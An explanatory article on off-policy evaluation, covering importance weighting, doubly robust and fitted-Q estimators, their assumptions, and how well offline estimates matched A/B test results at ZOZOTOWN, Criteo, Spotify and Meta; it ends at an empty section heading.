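# How well off-policy evaluation predicts what a learned policy does once deployed

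## What off-policy evaluation estimates and how it is checked

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. Companies use it to choose among recommendation and advertising systems, and researchers have applied it to robots, medical treatment and language models. A reliable estimate would be valuable because trying an unproven rule on live users or patients is expensive and sometimes dangerous, while records of past decisions usually exist already.

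Suppose a music service's home page recommends one item at each visit, a case close to the running example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026). Last month's log lists each visit, the item recommended and whether the user played it. An engineer wants to know how a new recommender would have done on those visits. The log shows this only where the new recommender would have chosen the same item, because nobody knows what a user would have done with an item that never appeared. Averaging over only the matching visits isn't reliable, since they may come mostly from people with mainstream tastes.

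A policy is a rule, often a learned one, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The logging policy, which many papers call the behaviour policy, is the one that chose the actions recorded in the log. The target policy is the new one under study. A policy's value is the average reward it would earn if it ran, or the average total reward over an episode when decisions come in sequence. The online outcome is what people measure when the target policy runs on a robot, in a clinical trial, or in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old policy or the new one. Uplift is the target policy's value minus the value of the policy now in use.

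In symbols, write $x$ for the situation, $a$ for the action and $r$ for the reward. The logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a|x)$ and the target policy with probability $\pi(a|x)$. The value of the target policy is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r], \quad \text{with } x \sim p(x),\; a \sim \pi(a|x),\; r \sim p(r|x,a).$$

The log supplies $n$ records $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$ in which the actions came from $\mu$ instead.

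### The estimators

The oldest remedy is to reweight the records. The probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took, $\mu(a_i|x_i)$, is that record's propensity. Its importance weight is the target policy's probability of the same action divided by the propensity, and the importance-weighted estimate is the average reward after multiplying each reward by its weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}, \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i.$$

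If the target policy is ten times as likely to choose an item as the logging policy was, the log holds a tenth as many records of that choice as the target policy would have produced, so each one gets a weight of ten. Many papers call this inverse propensity scoring. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) trace the method back at least to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and prove that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true value. The drawback is variance, which grows roughly with the square of the weights.

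A self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Normalising the weights introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. But it always keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards, whereas the unnormalised estimate of a click rate can exceed 100%. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran thousands of simulated experiments and found that the normalised form was usually more accurate despite its bias.

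The direct method dispenses with weights. An analyst fits a reward model $\hat q(x,a)$ to the log, a regression that predicts the reward of any action in any situation, and then averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

Its variance is usually much lower, because it doesn't divide by small probabilities. Its weakness is bias. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the analyst typically fits the model without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate for actions the old policy took often and poor for those the new policy prefers. More data may not help, because a straight-line model of a curved relationship stays wrong however long the log is.

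The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is an importance-weighted average of the model's errors. It averages out to zero if the model is right, and it removes the bias if the model is wrong but the propensities are right. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two, the model or the propensities, has to be accurate.

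All of this treats each decision as standing alone. When one action changes the next situation, as with a robot arm or a patient in intensive care, a weighted estimate has to multiply the weights of successive steps, and the products become unstable. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is a direct method for such cases. It learns a function $Q(x,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the target policy afterwards. The procedure starts from $Q_0 = 0$ and repeats a regression. For every logged transition from $x$ to the next situation $x'$, it sets a training target

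$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|x')\,Q_{k-1}(x',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards, and fits $Q_k(x,a)$ to those targets by least squares. The first round learns the immediate reward, the second looks two steps ahead, and so on. Averaging the final $Q$ over starting situations and the target policy's opening actions gives the estimate. No propensities enter at any point. Among the direct methods that Voloshin and colleagues compared, FQE did best when data were scarce, though across all 33 methods in their study there was no overall winner.

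### A worked example

Suppose a site has 1,000 records. The logging policy randomly showed item A 90% of the time and item B 10% of the time. The target policy always shows B. The log contains 100 showings of B, and users clicked on 8 of them.

Every showing of A has weight $0/0.9 = 0$ and every showing of B has weight $1/0.1 = 10$. The importance-weighted estimate is $(8 \times 10)/1{,}000$ and the self-normalised estimate is $80/1{,}000$, so both are 8%. They agree because B appeared exactly as often as its propensity implied. If B had happened to get 125 showings and 10 clicks, the importance-weighted estimate would have risen to 10% while the self-normalised estimate stayed at 8%.

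How much evidence is behind the 8%? The 900 showings of A contribute nothing. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{100 \times 10^2} = 100.$$

The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/100}$, about 2.7 percentage points, so any click rate for B from roughly 3% to 13% is plausible. (The standard error of the plain weighted estimate is slightly larger, 2.8 points, because the number of times B was shown also varies by chance.) If A's click rate is 6%, we cannot tell from this log whether switching to B would be an improvement.

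A large catalogue can make the weighted estimate very noisy. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 items with a target policy that spreads its recommendations evenly over the ten best. A logging policy that picks uniformly at random gives each item a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a log of 1,000 records contains on average one recommendation that the target policy might have made, and that record has a weight of 1,000. If the user played that item, the estimate is 100%; otherwise it is zero. Their simulated estimates clustered at those two extremes. When the logging policy chose only among the ten items that a rough prior model ranked highest, 1,000 records gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from uniform logging. However, restricting the log in this way risks never showing an item that the target policy would recommend.

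In the small example, suppose the reward model wrongly predicts a 5% click rate for B, so the direct method returns 5%. The doubly robust estimate adds the model's weighted errors, $10 \times (8 - 100 \times 0.05)/1{,}000 = 0.03$, or 3 percentage points, which corrects the estimate to 8%. Now suppose the log also records B's propensity as 20% when it was really 10%. The weights halve, so the importance-weighted estimate falls to 4% and the doubly robust estimate to 6.5%. The error is then 3 points for the direct method, 4 for importance weighting and 1.5 for the doubly robust estimate.

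This follows from a general result in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011). Let $\Delta$ be the error of the reward model and $\delta = 1 - \mu/\hat\mu$ the relative error of the propensity, where $\mu$ is the true propensity and $\hat\mu$ the recorded or estimated one. The bias of the direct method is the average of $\Delta$, and the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of the product $\Delta\delta$. When both errors are modest, their product is small. But a large propensity error can make the estimate worse. If the recorded propensity is a third of the true one, $\delta$ is $-2$, and the correction turns an error of $\Delta$ into one of $-2\Delta$.

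### What has to be true

The formulas give the target policy's value only under conditions that they cannot enforce. The condition most specific to OPE is support: the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy may take. Agarwal and Kakade note that if the two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of situations, a bias of about that size is in general unavoidable with any estimator. If the target policy in the 1,000-record example instead shows B half the time and a new item C, which the logging policy never showed, the other half, the importance-weighted estimate is 4%, as if nobody would click on C. The self-normalised estimate is 8%, as if C were as good as B. The effective sample size is still 100, so it does not reveal the problem, but the average weight does, because it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

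The propensities must also be correct. This is easy if the system stored them when it acted, but often it did not or could not. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a production system that mixes machine learning with hand-written business rules, so analysts have to estimate the propensities from the log. Voloshin and colleagues found that when those estimates are poor, weighted and doubly robust methods can do worse than a simple direct method.

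A third condition is that nothing missing from the log influenced both the action and the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient more aggressively because the patient looks gravely ill, but does not record that impression, aggressive treatment will look harmful. This problem cannot arise if a computer chose the actions at random with known probabilities, which is one reason web companies can meet this condition more easily than hospitals. The reward must also depend only on the action taken in that situation. This requirement fails when several recommendations on a page compete for the same click, or when users influence one another.

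OPE estimates what would have happened if the target policy had run while the log was being collected. Using that estimate as a prediction also requires assuming that users, items and tastes stay the same. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) separates changes that come from outside the system from changes that the system causes through its interactions. The second kind is a particular problem for OPE because a policy that has never run has not yet caused any changes.

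Last, the logged reward must measure what the organisation cares about, which a better estimator cannot ensure. An estimated click rate can be exactly right, and launching the policy can still be a mistake, if the clicks come from misleading headlines and the readers leave a month later.

### Scoring an estimate against the online outcome

Several measures describe how well offline estimates agree with online outcomes across a set of policies, and they can support opposite conclusions. The simplest is absolute error, the distance between estimate and outcome. Mean bias error keeps the sign, so it shows whether the estimates run high or low on average. The linear (Pearson) correlation is 1 when estimates and outcomes fall on a rising straight line, and the rank (Spearman) correlation is 1 when they put the policies in the same order. Sign agreement measures whether the estimate correctly predicted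 that the target policy would do better or worse than the policy now in use. Regret is the online value lost by launching the candidate with the highest estimate instead of the one that performs best online.

Robotics has added one more. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each of $N$ policies it finds the worst mis-ordering that involves that policy, measured by the real difference in performance, and averages the results:

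$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i < \hat R_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big],$$

where $R$ is real performance, $\hat R$ is the estimate, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two orders differ and 0 otherwise. Zero is perfect. Li and colleagues' complaint about rank correlation was that it charges the same for swapping two near-identical policies as for swapping a good one with a bad one.

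The table scores two invented estimators on four policies, on a site whose current policy has a known click rate of 5%.

| | Online outcome | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| Policy 2 | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Policy 3 | 6% | 26% | 8% |
| Policy 4 | 8% | 28% | 6% |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 points | 1 point |
| Mean bias error | | +20 points | 0 |
| Linear correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
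| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.01 |
| Correct side of 5% | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Regret | | 0 | 2 points |

Estimator X has perfect correlations, a perfect MMRV and no regret, but it overestimates every policy's value by 20 points. Comparing those values with the current policy's 5% would lead someone to launch policies 1 and 2 and make the site worse. If X also overestimated the current policy by 20 points, the errors would cancel in the difference, which is why some studies estimate uplift rather than value. Estimator Y gets every launch decision right but ranks the wrong policy first. Its mean bias error is zero because two errors of 2 points offset each other.

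Which score to prefer depends on how the estimates will be used. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written with healthcare in mind, argues that estimates used to choose among candidates need only correlate well with the true values, and it omits squared error from its results. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) agrees about selection but adds that deployment may still require an absolute estimate, to judge the policy's potential cost and danger. The choice of score can change which method looks best. On one group of simulated control tasks that Fu and colleagues tested in 2021, a version of FQE had the lowest absolute error and the lowest regret, but importance weighting and a doubly robust method had higher rank correlation.

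Correlation has a further defect, which bears on almost every comparison of offline estimates with online results: its size depends on things other than the quality of the estimates. Online outcomes are measurements, and they contain noise. If that noise is independent of everything else, the observed linear correlation is about

$$r_{\mathrm{observed}} \approx r_{\mathrm{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}},$$

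where $s$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true values and $e$ the standard error of each online measurement. A robot that succeeds half the time has a measured success rate with a standard error of about 7 points after 50 trials. Suppose the true success rates of the policies also have a standard deviation of 7 points. Flawless estimates would then show a correlation of only 0.71. Let the policies spread three times as widely, and the same flawless estimates reach 0.95 with no change in method.

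So a correlation of 0.7 among closely matched production systems may reflect better estimates than 0.9 among policies that range from untrained to expert. Li and colleagues argued for MMRV partly because small random differences between similar policies can sharply change the linear correlation in robot tests. But MMRV can never exceed the gap between the best and worst policy, so nearly equal policies get a low, and therefore good, score even if the estimator orders them at random. Reporting both metrics, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) and *SimFoundry* (2026) do, partly compensates for these weaknesses. Neither metric detects a constant offset like estimator X's, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, also reports the mean bias error.

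Absolute error also has to be judged against the differences between candidate policies. An error of 0.1 points is small if the policies differ by 2 points, but too large to tell them apart reliably if they differ by 0.05. Sign agreement has to be judged against how often launches are improvements. If nine in ten are, always predicting improvement gets the sign right 90% of the time.

### Backtests and forecasts

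Most published comparisons are backtests, in which the analyst computes an offline estimate for a policy whose online outcome is already known. In one public example, the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies for seven days in November 2019. One policy recommended items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which shifts recommendations towards items that have drawn clicks while still trying the rest. Saito, Aihara and colleagues used the log of one policy to estimate the click rate of the other, then compared the estimate with the other policy's recorded click rate (*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, 2021).

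On the campaign that covered all items, the random policy's click rate was 0.35% and Thompson sampling's was 0.50%, a gap of 0.15 percentage points. With 300,000 records logged under Thompson sampling, the typical error in estimating the random policy's click rate was about 0.05 points for importance weighting and 0.10 for the direct method. A doubly robust variant that shrinks large weights reduced this to 0.03. With only 10,000 records, the direct method was more accurate than importance weighting. Its error was 0.08 points, while importance weighting's was 0.19, which is larger than the gap between the policies.

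This is about as favourable a test as a real website can offer. Both logs come from the same week, catalogue and stream of visitors, so the assumption that conditions stay the same holds by design. The propensities are also good, because Saito and colleagues had the policies' actual parameters and could reconstruct the probabilities by simulation. Even so, the backtest can still benefit from hindsight. The shrinkage variant has a setting that controls how strongly it shrinks the weights. The automatic tuning procedure, which does not use the online outcome, chose a value whose error was 32% larger than that of the best setting. A researcher who reported only the best setting would overstate the accuracy achievable before launch. In the 2021 version of their study, Voloshin and colleagues call tuning impractical in OPE because there is no validation signal to tune against before launch.

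A forecast is harder because the analyst fixes the estimator and the estimate before launch, and the online outcome comes from a later month. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, point out that standard estimators value a policy as if it had run in the past, and practitioners then apply that value to the future. They propose weighting records by time as well as by action. To predict a Saturday, their estimator gives extra weight to logged Saturdays and no weight to other days, and a reward model accounts for what the day of the week does not explain. This removes bias if Saturdays resemble one another, but it discards most of the data. If visits were spread evenly over the week, the 100 effective records in the earlier example would shrink to about 14.

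Some recent work that uses OPE for launch decisions also leaves the question of drift open. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses past A/B tests to judge whether a policy that adapts to each user is worth deploying, and which candidate to pick. Its simulations start from a deliberately matched best case, and it states that the results do not establish robustness to change over time.

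## Advertising recommendations at Criteo: 39 A/B tests

Judging whether offline estimates can pick the good changes out of a long run of candidates takes many A/B tests on one system, because a backtest on two policies, like the one at ZOZOTOWN, gives little idea of this. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, by Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at Criteo (2018), uses the records of 39 such tests. Criteo is an advertising company whose system picks the products that each user sees in a banner. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations, and the reward came from clicks.

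Each test ran the production policy on a control group and a new policy on a test group. The online uplift is the test group's average reward minus the control group's. For the offline uplift, Gilotte and colleagues estimated the new policy's value from the control group's log alone, then subtracted the control group's average reward. They could also have estimated the old policy's value from the test group's log, but the two comparisons would not have been independent because both would have used the same online uplift.

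As at ZOZOTOWN, the log covers the same period as the outcome it is used to predict. Drift over time therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and a real forecast would probably do worse than the results below.

### Whole rankings as actions

Each action in this log is a whole ranking of products, because a product's slot affects how many clicks it gets. If 100 products were eligible for six slots, there would be about 860 billion possible rankings (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95), more than the number of recommendations in all 39 tests.

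The weights become enormous because probabilities multiply. A typical ranking policy fills the slots one at a time, drawing each product at random but favouring those with higher scores, so the probability of a ranking is a product of one factor per slot. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to make each of six choices, the ranking's importance weight is $3^6 = 729$. If it is ten times as likely, the weight is a million.

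Neither self-normalisation nor a doubly robust correction helps much here. With billions of records, the average weight is already close to 1, so dividing by it changes little. A doubly robust estimate needs a model that explains the rewards, but click rates in display advertising are typically around one in a thousand. Even a perfect model would predict 0.001 or 0.002 for an event whose outcome is 0 or 1, so almost all the noise would remain.

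### What a cap removes

The usual remedy is to cap the weights at some maximum $c$:

$$\bar w_i = \min(w_i, c), \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{cap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bar w_i r_i.$$

This limits the influence of any one record, but it also throws away reward. In the 1,000-record example, every showing of item B had a weight of 10, and a cap of 5 would halve the estimated click rate from 8% to 4%. In general, let $\kappa = \bar w/w$ be the share of a record's weight that survives the cap. The capped estimate then falls short of the true value by

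$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-\kappa)\,r\big],$$

where the average is over what the target policy would do. Rewards are never negative, so the capped estimate is never too high on average. The loss falls on the actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one, and it is small only if those actions earn little. That is an awkward property in a tool for finding improvements, since engineers usually propose a new policy because they expect its new choices to be good.

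A larger cap reduces the bias and raises the variance. For one production test, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap that would keep both below 1%, the uplift they usually want to detect. No cap did, because the variance was low enough only below a cap of about $10^2$ and the bias only above about $10^{23}$.

The figure of $10^{23}$ comes from a worst-case bound, which assumes that every recommendation affected by the cap would have earned the maximum reward. With click rates near one in a thousand, the actual bias at a given cap is likely to be far smaller. The calculation shows that no cap gives both a usable variance and a guarantee of low bias, though a cap of 100 may not ruin the estimate in practice.

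### Putting the lost reward back

Since they could not bound the bias usefully, Gilotte and colleagues tried to model it. The simplest model is self-normalisation, applied to the capped weights. As the log grows, this estimate tends to

$$\frac{\sum_i \bar w_i r_i}{\sum_i \bar w_i} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\kappa r]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\kappa]} = V(\pi) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r,\kappa)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\kappa]}.$$

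Dividing by the average surviving share scales the estimate back up, as though the part removed by the cap had the same average reward as the rest. This correction is exact when reward and capping are unrelated. If the cap removes the largest share where rewards are high, the covariance between reward and surviving share is negative and the estimate is still too low.

Their example has two kinds of customer. Registered customers make up 10% of the traffic and earn 10 each under the current policy, and unknown customers make up 90% and earn 1. The current policy's value is therefore $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. A new policy shows registered customers more good deals, which raises their figure to 12 and leaves the others at 1, so its true value is 2.1. Because the new policy changes what registered customers see, only 70% of their weight survives the cap, while unknown customers keep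 all of theirs. The normalised estimate is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{1.74}{0.97} \approx 1.8.$$

A policy that is about 10% better than the current one looks about 6% worse, because the rescaling spreads the missing weight over all customers, although all of it came from those who earn the most. Gilotte and colleagues noticed that several of the 39 tests involved changes of this kind.

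The remedy is to normalise within each group $g$ and then combine the groups in proportion to their size:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{group}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i \in g} \bar w_i r_i}{\sum_{i \in g} \bar w_i}.$$

This gives $0.7 \times 12/0.7 = 12$ for registered customers, 1 for unknown ones, and the correct 2.1 overall. To choose the groups in practice, Gilotte and colleagues trained a model on separate data to predict reward from the situation alone, then grouped situations with similar predictions.

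Taken to its limit, the same idea makes every situation its own group. Let $\bar\kappa(x)$ be the average surviving share in situation $x$ under the new policy. The per-context estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{context}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\bar w_i r_i}{\bar\kappa(x_i)}.$$

The surviving share $\bar\kappa(x)$ cannot be estimated from the log alone, because most situations rarely recur exactly. But it depends only on the two policies' probabilities, not on clicks, so an analyst can estimate it by sampling rankings from the new policy for that situation. Gilotte and colleagues used a sampling scheme that gives an unbiased estimate of $1/\bar\kappa$, whereas inverting the average of a few draws would give a biased one. The sum needs only the records with a click, which saves much computation when clicks are rare. If the policies hardly overlap in some situation, $\bar\kappa$ is tiny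 and the corrected weight can again far exceed the cap, so the cap must be lowered for that situation.

Normalising by context removes the bias that comes from differences between situations, but not the bias that comes from differences between rankings within a situation. Gilotte and colleagues expected the remaining bias to be small because an advertisement is an unsolicited attempt to influence someone who already has an intention, so clicks depend more on the user than on the banner. That is plausible for advertising, but any uplift consists of the banner's effect. Suppose, in a variant of their example, that the estimator discards 30% of the new recommendations to registered customers and leaves the other 70% untouched. If the untouched recommendations still earn 10 and the whole gain comes from the discarded ones, normalising within the group gives 10 again, so the estimated value is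 1.9 and shows no improvement.

### Results on the 39 tests

Gilotte and colleagues compared four estimators, all with a cap of 100. They left out uncapped weighting because its confidence intervals would have been too wide to show whether any change was good or bad. In the table, precision is the share of policies judged improvements offline that were also improvements online, and the false-negative rate is the share of real improvements that the offline estimate missed. The uncertainties correspond to 10%–90% intervals from resampling.

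| Estimator | Correlation of uplifts | Precision | False-negative rate | Width of confidence interval, relative to plain capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain capping | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.28 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 1 |
| Global normalisation | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Normalisation by group | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation by context | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.09 | 0.8 |

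Plain capping may have given a negative correlation because a cap removes more reward from policies that depart further from production. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would have left the correlation unchanged, as with estimator X in the earlier table. Suppose a cautious change raises clicks by 0.5% and loses 2% of its reward to the cap, so its estimated uplift is about −1.5%. If a bolder change raises clicks by 2% but loses 10%, its estimated uplift is about −8%, and the better policy gets the lower score. Gilotte and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to plain capping always underestimating and their tests containing more positive results than negative ones. The correlation was −0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.35, so its sign could also easily be due to chance.

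The per-context estimator is the best in every column, though its precision is barely different from the grouped version's. Its correlation of 0.49 means that the offline uplifts account for about a quarter of the variation in the online ones. Noise in the online measurements lowers the correlation, so the estimates may be somewhat better than this figure indicates. Of the policies predicted to be improvements, 44% were not. Precision, like sign agreement, has to be judged against the share of changes that were improvements, but Gilotte and colleagues say only that positive results outnumbered negative ones.

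The low false-negative rate is the more useful result for a company that wants to screen ideas before testing them, and Gilotte and colleagues consider missing an improvement the worse error. However, they developed the estimators at Criteo, scored them on Criteo's past tests, and did not confirm the ranking on a later batch of tests.

### Work since 2018

Criteo's researchers later turned to a different use of the same mathematics. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, accept that OPE cannot generally replace A/B tests and use importance weights to make the tests themselves more precise. In the 2018 setting, the reward lost to a cap was unknown because nobody had run the new policy. During an A/B test somebody is running it, so an analyst can estimate that loss from the test group and add it back. Sakhi and colleagues call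 the result a regularised estimate with a bias correction, and they derive the version that minimises an approximation to its variance. For single decisions, with a share $\beta$ of users on the new policy and $N$ records from both groups together, it is

$$\hat U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i) - \mu(a_i|x_i)}{\beta\,\pi(a_i|x_i) + (1-\beta)\,\mu(a_i|x_i)}\; r_i.$$

With an even split, every weight lies between −2 and 2. If the policies never take the same action, the formula reduces to the ordinary difference between the groups' averages. If one policy shows a banner 50% of the time and the other 40%, clicks on it get a weight of only $0.10/0.45 \approx 0.22$, because they provide little information about which policy is better. For two identical policies, the estimate is exactly zero, whereas an ordinary A/B test would still show a difference due to chance.

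In simulations with ten actions and evenly split traffic, this cut the variance by a factor of 19 when the policies were similar, 2.8 when they were less similar and 1.1 when they had little in common. The gain also disappears when the reward arrives only after many interactions, because small differences in each decision compound. Poorly estimated propensities can make the estimate worse than the ordinary estimate, and Sakhi and colleagues offer a more cautious variant for that case. They did not check any of this against Criteo's A/B tests.

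Others have pursued the same idea. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proves that a closely related estimator never has higher variance than the ordinary one. The experiments in that paper are also simulated. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, also change which actions users see, favouring those on which the policies disagree. In simulation, their method matched the accuracy of a balanced A/B test using 39–51% of the traffic.

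*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports a simulation in which OPE compared two similar policies more accurately than an A/B test, though OPE is usually seen as the weaker method. Importance weighting on one policy's log picked the worse policy in 9% of trials, while comparing the group averages from an A/B test did so in 27%. The offline estimates of each policy's value were noisier, but both came from the same records, so a lucky sample raised both and much of the error cancelled in the difference. This advantage depends on moderate importance weights, which Criteo's rankings did not have.

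No later published study appears to have compared offline reward estimates with dozens of A/B tests, as the 2018 study did. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) used a single experiment, with over 40 million users of a short-video platform, and correlated offline estimates with online results across its days. The method reweights each item, rather than the whole ranking, according to how likely users are to see the item at its new position. This assumes that neighbouring items do not matter. For the new policy on the platform's main feed, the correlation was 0.91 for explicit signals such as likes and 0.17 for implicit ones such as watching to the end. A daily correlation can be high simply because the offline and online figures both rise on good days and fall on bad ones, so it is weak evidence that the method can tell a better policy from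 a worse one.

At Meta, auctions, filters and business rules all help decide which advertisement appears. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that the probability of the final choice, its propensity, is therefore typically neither logged nor well defined. They instead use a reward model, trained with extra weight on logged impressions that resemble the candidates' choices. On production traffic, this model with a doubly robust correction identified the best candidate more often than the five alternatives they tried.

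The closest study in size, also from Meta, is *Impression Share Prediction* (Malmir, Nassif and colleagues, 2026), which followed 150 candidate models through about five weeks of A/B tests. It uses data from each model's earliest period online to predict how the model will divide impressions among advertising goals such as clicks and video views, rather than how much reward it will earn. Even with that online data, a standard predictor had a 20% larger error than guessing the historical average for unfamiliar models in their first hour, while a predictor that also used the previous two hours of auction conditions had a 22% smaller error.

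## Playlist recommendations at Spotify: twelve policies ranked from logs

Gilotte and colleagues wanted to know whether a given change would beat the policy in use. A team with far more ideas than it can A/B test also needs to rank the candidates against one another to choose which to test. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) examined how well logs from the music service Spotify could be used to produce such a ranking. In the summer of 2018 they ran 12 policies online, each for about 1% of users, and estimated the values of the same 12 policies from one production log.

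The policies filled the app's home page with playlists, choosing from about 200 candidates plus whatever the user had played recently. Each playlist the user saw earned a reward of 1 if the user streamed at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Gruson and colleagues assumed that this reward did not depend on the other playlists on the page. They acknowledge that this is probably false, but the assumption reduces the number of possible actions to about 200, compared with billions of rankings at Criteo, so the importance weights can stay much smaller.

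Each policy collected 44 to 48 million records online, enough to tell which policy was better in all but one of the 66 pairs. Noise in the online outcomes therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement with the offline estimates. Gruson and colleagues number the policies in order of their online results, from 1, the baseline, to 12, whose streaming rate was 1.56 times the baseline's. Each policy's offline estimate used all 1.34 million records in the offline log.

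### Four settings, four rankings

The table compares four ways of estimating the same 12 values. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of policies in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, 66. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. Values and errors are multiples of the baseline's streaming rate, and the mean absolute error covers the 11 policies other than the baseline.

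| Setting | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order | Policy ranked first, and its online value | Rank given to policy 12 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000,000 | 0.424 | 47 | Policy 4, 1.38 | 4th | 0.51 |
| Cap of 100 | 0.333 | 44 | Policy 4, 1.38 | 7th | 1.10 |
| Cap of 100,000, normalised | 0.636 | 54 | Policy 11, 1.49 | 2nd | 0.69 |
| No cap, 6,285 randomised sessions | 0.394 | 46 | Policy 7, 1.42 | 6th | 0.46 |

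Global normalisation, which Gilotte and colleagues had tried at Criteo, gave the only ranking that was clearly better than chance (the correlation of a random ordering of 12 policies has a standard deviation of 0.22). It put the two best policies on top but in the wrong order, so a team that launched its first choice would have fallen short of the best policy by only 0.07 times the baseline rate. Both unnormalised estimates from the production log put policy 4 first, although it was the fourth-worst of the 12.

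In the randomised sessions, users saw playlists in a completely random layout. This gives every candidate a fair chance but makes for poor recommendations, so Spotify could show these layouts to only a small fraction of users. The resulting sample was too small to rank the policies reliably. Its estimates still had the lowest mean absolute error, so someone who wanted accurate values would have preferred them to those from the setting that ranked the policies best.

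The cap of 100 did worst on both counts, yet it produced the narrowest confidence intervals. Capping the weights at 100 instead of a million cut the standard error to about a twelfth, but the standard error measures only how much an estimate would vary from one log to another. As at Criteo, the cap also removes a different share of each policy's reward, which distorts the ranking. More data would not help, because the cap would still remove the same share of each policy's reward and the intervals would shrink further around the wrong values.

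Significance tests were badly misleading at a cap of 100. Of the 66 pairs of policies, 57 differed significantly, but 19 of those were in the opposite order online. With normalisation and the higher cap, only 28 pairs differed significantly, but 26 of them were in the right order. Six policies were then statistically indistinguishable from policy 11, the apparent winner, and those seven included the five that were actually the best. The estimates were therefore useful for cutting 12 candidates to seven before an A/B test.

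### Gains that were too large

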